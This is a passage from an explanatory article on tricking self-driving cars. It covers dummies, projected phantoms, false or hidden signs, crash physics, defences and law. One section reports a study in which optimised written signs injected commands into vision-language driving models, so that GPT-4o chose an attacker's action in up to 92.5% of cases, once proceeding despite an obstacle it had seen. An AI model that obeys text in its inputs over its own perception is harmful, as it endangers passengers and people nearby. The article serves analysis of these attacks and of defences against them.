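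Ordinary cars appear to rely less on maps. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition. They found no evidence that the systems from 12 of these brands, including all the brands they tested, used anything except cameras. This is only suggestive, since a manual may leave out such details. The team could rule out maps as the reason its own attacks failed, because no map would list temporary signs on the roof of a car park.

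### Written commands and language models

The attacks so far exploit software that recognises a fixed set of signs, mostly by shape and colour. A newer kind of driving software uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. The model can read any text in view and may treat it as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, an experimental driving program. It passes pictures from six cameras to a vision-language model and asks the model a series of questions about the scene to get an action, such as braking or turning left. The team added a sign with a short written command to real driving photographs. A language model proposed wordings, and a search program selected the wording and colours that most often produced the action the team wanted. The attacker needed to know the program's questions and be able to query its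 model, but didn't need access to the model's internal workings.

The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the attacker's intended action. The team had not used these photographs to design the signs.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving photographs | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
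| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is large. The effect on InternVL, a smaller open model, is much less impressive on driving photographs, because the model chose the action the attack was meant to cause in a third of cases even without a sign. The sign raised that share by about 18 percentage points, and the spread in both figures was around 15 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its being better at reading text. If so, better models may be easier to mislead in this way.

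GPT-4o also explained its choices. In the robot test, a second small vehicle blocked the way and the right answer was to stop. The model's reply identified the obstacle and noted the risk of a collision, but recommended going ahead because the sign suggested it was safe. The model erred by giving a paper sign more weight than an obstacle it had correctly identified. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but the controlled comparison with and without the sign supports this explanation.

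Both wording and appearance contributed to the signs' success, but wording mattered more in most tests. In tests meant to make DriveLM proceed, the full method succeeded with GPT-4o in 84 percent of cases. The success rate fell to 66 percent without optimised colours and to 58 percent with a poorly chosen phrase. Individual signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

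The test setups differed greatly from a deployed robotaxi. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, reports 81.8 percent success "on driverless cars", but that figure comes from photographs. The only vehicle tested was a small robot in a university corridor, and the robot's percentages count the commands the model gave, not collisions. Both models were off the shelf, with no special training for driving. A photograph also gives the model only one look at the scene, whereas a moving car would query it repeatedly and might receive conflicting answers.

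The most alarming examples make a car go when it should stop. A robotaxi with lidar and a separate emergency brake would have some protection against those, because the brake responds to the measured distance to an obstacle, not to text. The brake would not protect against a written command to stop, because it can only slow the car and can't override a needless stop. A language model that followed the command could therefore halt the car while every other safety system was working normally.

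The study's targets included commands to stop, but it doesn't report their success rate separately. Whether a sign with a few words could reliably stop a robotaxi would depend on how much control the company gave such a model and whether the car could tell a road worker's instructions from a passer-by's.

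## Forced stops and spoofed signs compared: harm, cost, defence and law

A dummy in the road and a false stop sign both make a car stop where it could have driven on, which mainly endangers the people in the car and drivers behind it. Hiding a real stop sign can make a car drive on where it should have stopped, which endangers people who are crossing its path and have no reason to expect it to keep going.

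The table compares the four tricks. The reliability figures aren't directly comparable, because some count cars that braked or stopped and others count symbols on a dashboard.

| | Solid dummy | Phantom | False sign | Hidden sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Little | Some | None for a plain picture of a sign, a lot for a disguised one | None to remove a sign, a lot to alter one subtly |
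| Reliability shown | Cars stopped short in 60% of AAA's night runs, with large differences between cars elsewhere | One car slowed and another stopped, with no success rates | Displayed in 97% of runs on production cars; robotaxis stopped in three of four filmed attempts | Missing from the display in 2 of 30 combinations |
| System tested | AEB and driver assistance | Driver assistance | Sign recognition in two cars; Waymo robotaxis | Sign recognition in four cars |
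| Likely harm | Collision from behind, blocked road | The same | The same | Collision with crossing traffic or a pedestrian |
| Effect on human drivers | Most would also brake or swerve | Small if they have time to look | Small for a disguised sign, larger for a realistic one | None from a subtle change, but a missing sign affects everyone |
| Traces left | The dummy and the car's recordings | Mainly the car's recordings | The sign, unless someone is wearing it, and the car's recordings | The altered or missing sign |

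Crashes at junctions tend to be worse than rear-end ones. Teoh and colleagues judged that 72 percent of side-on crashes between vehicles were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, compared with 20 percent of front-to-rear crashes. These were ordinary robotaxi crashes with no known trickery. Only 36 were side-on, but the gap is too large to be chance.

A car that misses a stop sign can still avoid a collision, because it should brake for a lorry it detects in the junction whether or not it knows it had to stop. The greatest danger comes from traffic that appears too late for the car to react, and junctions often have stop signs for this reason.

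### When the car behind can't stop

Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one second apart, so the gap between them is 13.9 m. The front car brakes at 7 m/s² for a dummy and stops in 13.8 m, which gives the driver behind 27.7 m to stop. She brakes just as hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, and covers 20.8 m in that time. The remaining 6.9 m is half the distance she needs, so she hits the stationary car at about 35 km/h.

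If both cars brake equally hard and the front one has stopped before the impact, the impact speed is

v(impact) = √(2av(t − h))

where v is their initial speed, a is the deceleration, t is the second driver's reaction time and h is the gap in seconds. There is no collision if she reacts within the gap, so the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend would have been enough here. A lorry may need more. If a lorry can brake at only 5 m/s², even a driver who reacts in exactly one second would hit the car at about 27 km/h.

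The danger is much smaller if the front car stops gently. Braking at 3 m/s², it would stop in 32 m, and the driver behind could avoid hitting it by braking at about 3.8 m/s², even with the same slow reaction. A dummy that a robotaxi detects from far away may therefore cause a delay but little danger.

Crash reports show that drivers often hit robotaxis from behind, but usually not because of a sudden stop. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

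Only six of the rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, but one of these killed a motorcyclist, who was thrown into the path of another car. In another crash, the Waymo had braked and changed lanes for a dog. A couple more may have followed phantom braking, including one in which the car stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle". Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in this period, so such crashes are rare. However, the descriptions come from Waymo, and in another 13 rear-end crashes the Waymo was moving and may have been braking.

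In the earlier data from Teoh and colleagues, other vehicles ran into the back of driverless Waymos in 13 two-vehicle crashes, while Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead in only two. Judging by the crash rates per mile given earlier, this imbalance mostly reflects how rarely a Waymo hits the car in front, although frequent stops without warning would produce the same pattern.

A Zoox crash in the Understanding AI review is closer to a forced stop. The Zoox braked because an oncoming car in the opposite turning lane "accelerated abruptly". Another vehicle then hit the Zoox from behind, and the Zoox's test driver reported an injury. Nothing suggests the oncoming driver meant to cause this, but someone could make the same movement on purpose.

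A stopped car can also cause a crash after other drivers have had time to see it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went around it over the next two minutes or so. An SUV then tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. A forced stop on a fast road could have the same result even if the car braked gently.

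### Crude acts and subtle attacks

Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could design a pattern that confuses its software, or knock the sign over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this comparison in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to criticise research on image attacks. Knocking over a sign requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and may not work on a deployed car.

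Signs also fall over in the wind, and shops were already selling shirts with road signs on them in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues argue that cars must be able to handle such situations with or without attackers. They doubt the value of a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

They also argue that if an attacker has an easier method that doesn't depend on a recognition error, research on recognition errors may be missing something important about the system's security. A dummy is an even clearer example than a missing sign, because the software can recognise everything in the scene correctly, including that the way is blocked, and the car still stops. The traffic cone on the bonnet is similar, and the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "delightfully low-tech" (Schneier (2023), in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*).

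Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Nearly all the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. Hiding a sign is hard when the car remembers signs it has already detected, but removing the sign beforehand would have left the car with nothing to remember. Gilmer and colleagues' claim of 100 percent success is too strong, though, if it covers the car's behaviour as well as the camera's detection. The camera can't detect a missing stop sign, but a robotaxi with that sign on its map could still stop.

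The argument for subtle attacks is that they may be harder to notice, affect only machines, and work repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree, saying that an attacker may have better deniability and be able to use a subtle attack for longer before anyone detects it. But they argue that attackers don't need these advantages, since an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. They could not find a compelling real case that required a change nobody could see.

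These advantages matter most for hidden signs. A missing stop sign endangers every driver who doesn't know the junction, so someone will probably report it. But people can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so the stickers might stay in place for weeks and could affect every vulnerable car that passes.

Subtlety helps an attacker less with forced stops, because a car standing in the road is conspicuous whatever caused it. A subtle method can still hide the cause, which would matter to someone who wanted the company to be blamed. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might stage such stops to damage a competitor's reputation, and that others might have political or financial motives, as in denial-of-service attacks on websites. These motives are speculative. The people known to have stopped robotaxis on purpose used cones, a printed shirt or their own bodies, and several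 published the videos.

### Which defences help against which trick

Comparing sensor readings should expose a projected pedestrian, but it doesn't help against a solid dummy that every sensor detects. It also helps little against a false sign, since a printed sign is about as flat and solid as a real one. Real signs have a coating that reflects lidar strongly, which a poster or shirt may lack, but the car would still need to obey a real sign that is worn or dirty.

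Carmakers disagree about whether more sensors make a car safer. Elon Musk claims that extra sensors introduce conflicting data and reduce safety, according to an Electrek report on a New Jersey bill that would regulate the hardware in self-driving cars. Conflicting data do require a rule for deciding which sensor to trust, and a bad rule could make a car ignore a person. But a car with only cameras faces the same uncertainty with less evidence to resolve it, so his argument is a weak general case against extra sensors.

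Tracking an object over time filters out brief flashes but not a dummy, which stays where it is. Maps and the memory of past detections mainly guard against hidden signs, so they do little to prevent a forced stop.

#### Braking in stages

A car that is unsure about an obstacle could brake gently while it collects more evidence, then harder if that evidence suggests the obstacle is real. Braking gently at first also protects the driver behind, as the rear-end example shows.

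Braking in stages lengthens the stopping distance if the obstacle is real. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, then at 7 m/s². With the usual half-second delay, it needs about 28 m to stop instead of 21 m. If a child appears 21 m ahead, a car that brakes hard immediately would just avoid her, while one that brakes in stages would hit her at about 36 km/h.

Staged braking is therefore a good response to a figure the car can't clearly identify at 50 m, but a bad one at 20 m. It is still much better than the one-second delay in Uber's test car. The car could also consider the traffic behind it, although a vehicle close behind can't justify hitting a pedestrian.

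#### Remote staff and fleet alerts

Remote staff can't prevent a sudden stop, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second while someone looks at the camera images. But they can reduce how long the car stays stopped, since a person may quickly recognise a shop mannequin and authorise the car to steer around it.

That help is sometimes slow. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami stopped abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked a motorway entrance for 45 minutes until a tow truck removed it, according to a passenger's account in the Understanding AI article. In Arizona, another Waymo stood on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes after he got out while it was moving. Neither case involved a trick, but a company that takes this long to deal with ordinary faults will probably be no faster when someone stops a car deliberately.

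A fleet alert would pass information from one car to the rest. California already requires something similar in emergencies. First responders can electronically mark an area, and the company must make its cars leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*.

Alerts should work best against a fixed false sign. Once staff have confirmed that a poster is not a stop sign, the company can tell every car to ignore it, which stops the attack from working repeatedly. An alert about a dummy is less useful because a person could be standing in the same place a minute later. It could warn other cars to slow down early or take another street. But if the company diverted its whole fleet, one dummy would close the street to all its cars. Public tests of fleet alerts and staged braking against deliberate tricks are hard to find, so these judgements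 rest mainly on how the tricks work.

### Why disbelief fails against a convincing dummy

A company could make its cars ignore human-like figures that are probably dummies, but this would do less harm than stopping only if more than 99.9 percent of those figures were dummies. This assumes, as in the earlier braking threshold, that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If a car meets 1,000 dummies and one person, stopping for all of them causes 1,000 needless stops. Ignoring them all causes one death or serious injury, which is equally bad on this scale.

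Nearly all human-like figures in real roads are people, so even a good dummy detector could mislabel more people than it caught dummies. Suppose one in every 1,000 of these figures is a dummy, and the detector catches 99 percent of dummies but mistakes 1 percent of people for dummies. Among 100,000 figures, it would correctly identify 99 dummies and wrongly label 999 people as dummies, so about 91 percent of the "dummies" it reported would be people.

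Ignoring dummies would be worthwhile only if the detector mistook no more than about one person in a million for a dummy. No pedestrian test described so far comes close to demonstrating such accuracy. The calculation also assumes that hitting a dummy does no damage, which is optimistic for a solid object.

The errors would also affect some people more than others, because someone in a bulky costume or lying motionless after a fall may look more like a dummy than an ordinary pedestrian does. A car that ignored people who look like dummies would be far worse than one that pranksters can stop. The car can still steer around a suspected dummy if there is enough room, as it would for a person.

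### Obstruction, endangerment and tampering with signs

Existing law covers much of this. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally put something on a road or interfere with a traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. This could apply to both a dummy and an altered stop sign, whether or not the car drives itself.

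Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a more serious offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, for anyone who endangers road users and so causes an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages.

California's traffic law forbids defacing, knocking down or removing an official sign without authority. It also bans displaying an imitation of one in view of a road, and bars pedestrians from suddenly stepping into the path of a car that is dangerously close. A realistic false stop sign on a post clearly fits the ban on imitations. It is less certain that a shirt printed with a stop sign does, and the disguised pictures that Ma and colleagues tested are even harder to classify. A court might have to decide whether a picture counts as an imitation if only a machine detects the resemblance.

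Endangerment is easier to prove after a hard stop in heavy traffic than after a gentle one on an empty street. The person's purpose may also matter, since someone who steps out after misjudging the traffic didn't mean to stop a car.

#### Whether tricking a sensor is hacking

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from the 1980s, when lawmakers were thinking of people who broke into computers. Someone who holds up a false sign gives the car misleading input without breaking into its computer, and the software works as designed.

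In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to hypothetical cases and concluded that it was unclear whether tricking a robot counts as hacking. The law's wording is broad, and courts had interpreted it expansively. A later passage, quoted in Boing Boing's *danger will robinson* (2018), considers a founder who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car. The founder has arguably transmitted information to the car on purpose, so the CFAA could apply.

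But the same reasoning could apply to a shoplifter who uses make-up to fool a shop's facial recognition. Calo and colleagues want the law to reach people who endanger others by tricking a car, without catching those who reasonably try to avoid surveillance. The techniques are similar, so a definition of hacking based only on technique can't separate the two. Laws on endangerment seem better suited to forced stops because they depend on the danger to people.

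The Supreme Court has since narrowed part of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned people who misuse access they already have to a computer. Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the case as a dispute over a core definition in the law. The decision doesn't settle whether showing a picture to a camera counts as transmitting harmful information.

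A hacking charge would be hardest to support for a solid dummy, because the car's sensors correctly detect something in the way. The case would be stronger for false laser pulses, since the attacker sends signals directly into a sensor to create false data.

The uncertainty also affects people who test cars in good faith. Schneier and colleagues warn that testing the security of any operational system potentially violates the Act, in a paper he introduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*. Researchers had targeted the systems of companies including Tesla. Calo and colleagues call for an exemption for research that aims to improve systems or hold their makers to account. They also argue that a company that fails to anticipate tricks is as irresponsible as one with inadequate security in general, which would make carmakers partly responsible.

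#### New laws in 2025 and 2026

Recent American measures mostly regulate the companies that make or run driverless cars. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that officers could previously cite only human drivers, and that the state's motor vehicle department reviews each notice. The law sets no specific punishment for companies that receive repeated notices, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles.

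From July 2028, another California law will penalise robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version of the bill, describes the penalties as civil rather than criminal. That version also set requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual override systems, all of which could help clear a car that someone had stopped on purpose.

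There is no equivalent national law yet. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 would set nationwide standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported in May that bills to expand the use of driverless cars had stalled in at least eight states and that federal legislation had not yet passed Congress.

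A proposal in Virginia comes closer to addressing deliberate tricks. It would require manufacturers to certify that they have taken reasonable action to protect the driving system from cybersecurity threats, including unauthorised access or interference. It is doubtful that "interference" includes a dummy in the road. California's 30-minute limit is more practical, because a manufacturer can do little to stop people from putting things in front of its cars but can make sure that someone arrives quickly to move them.
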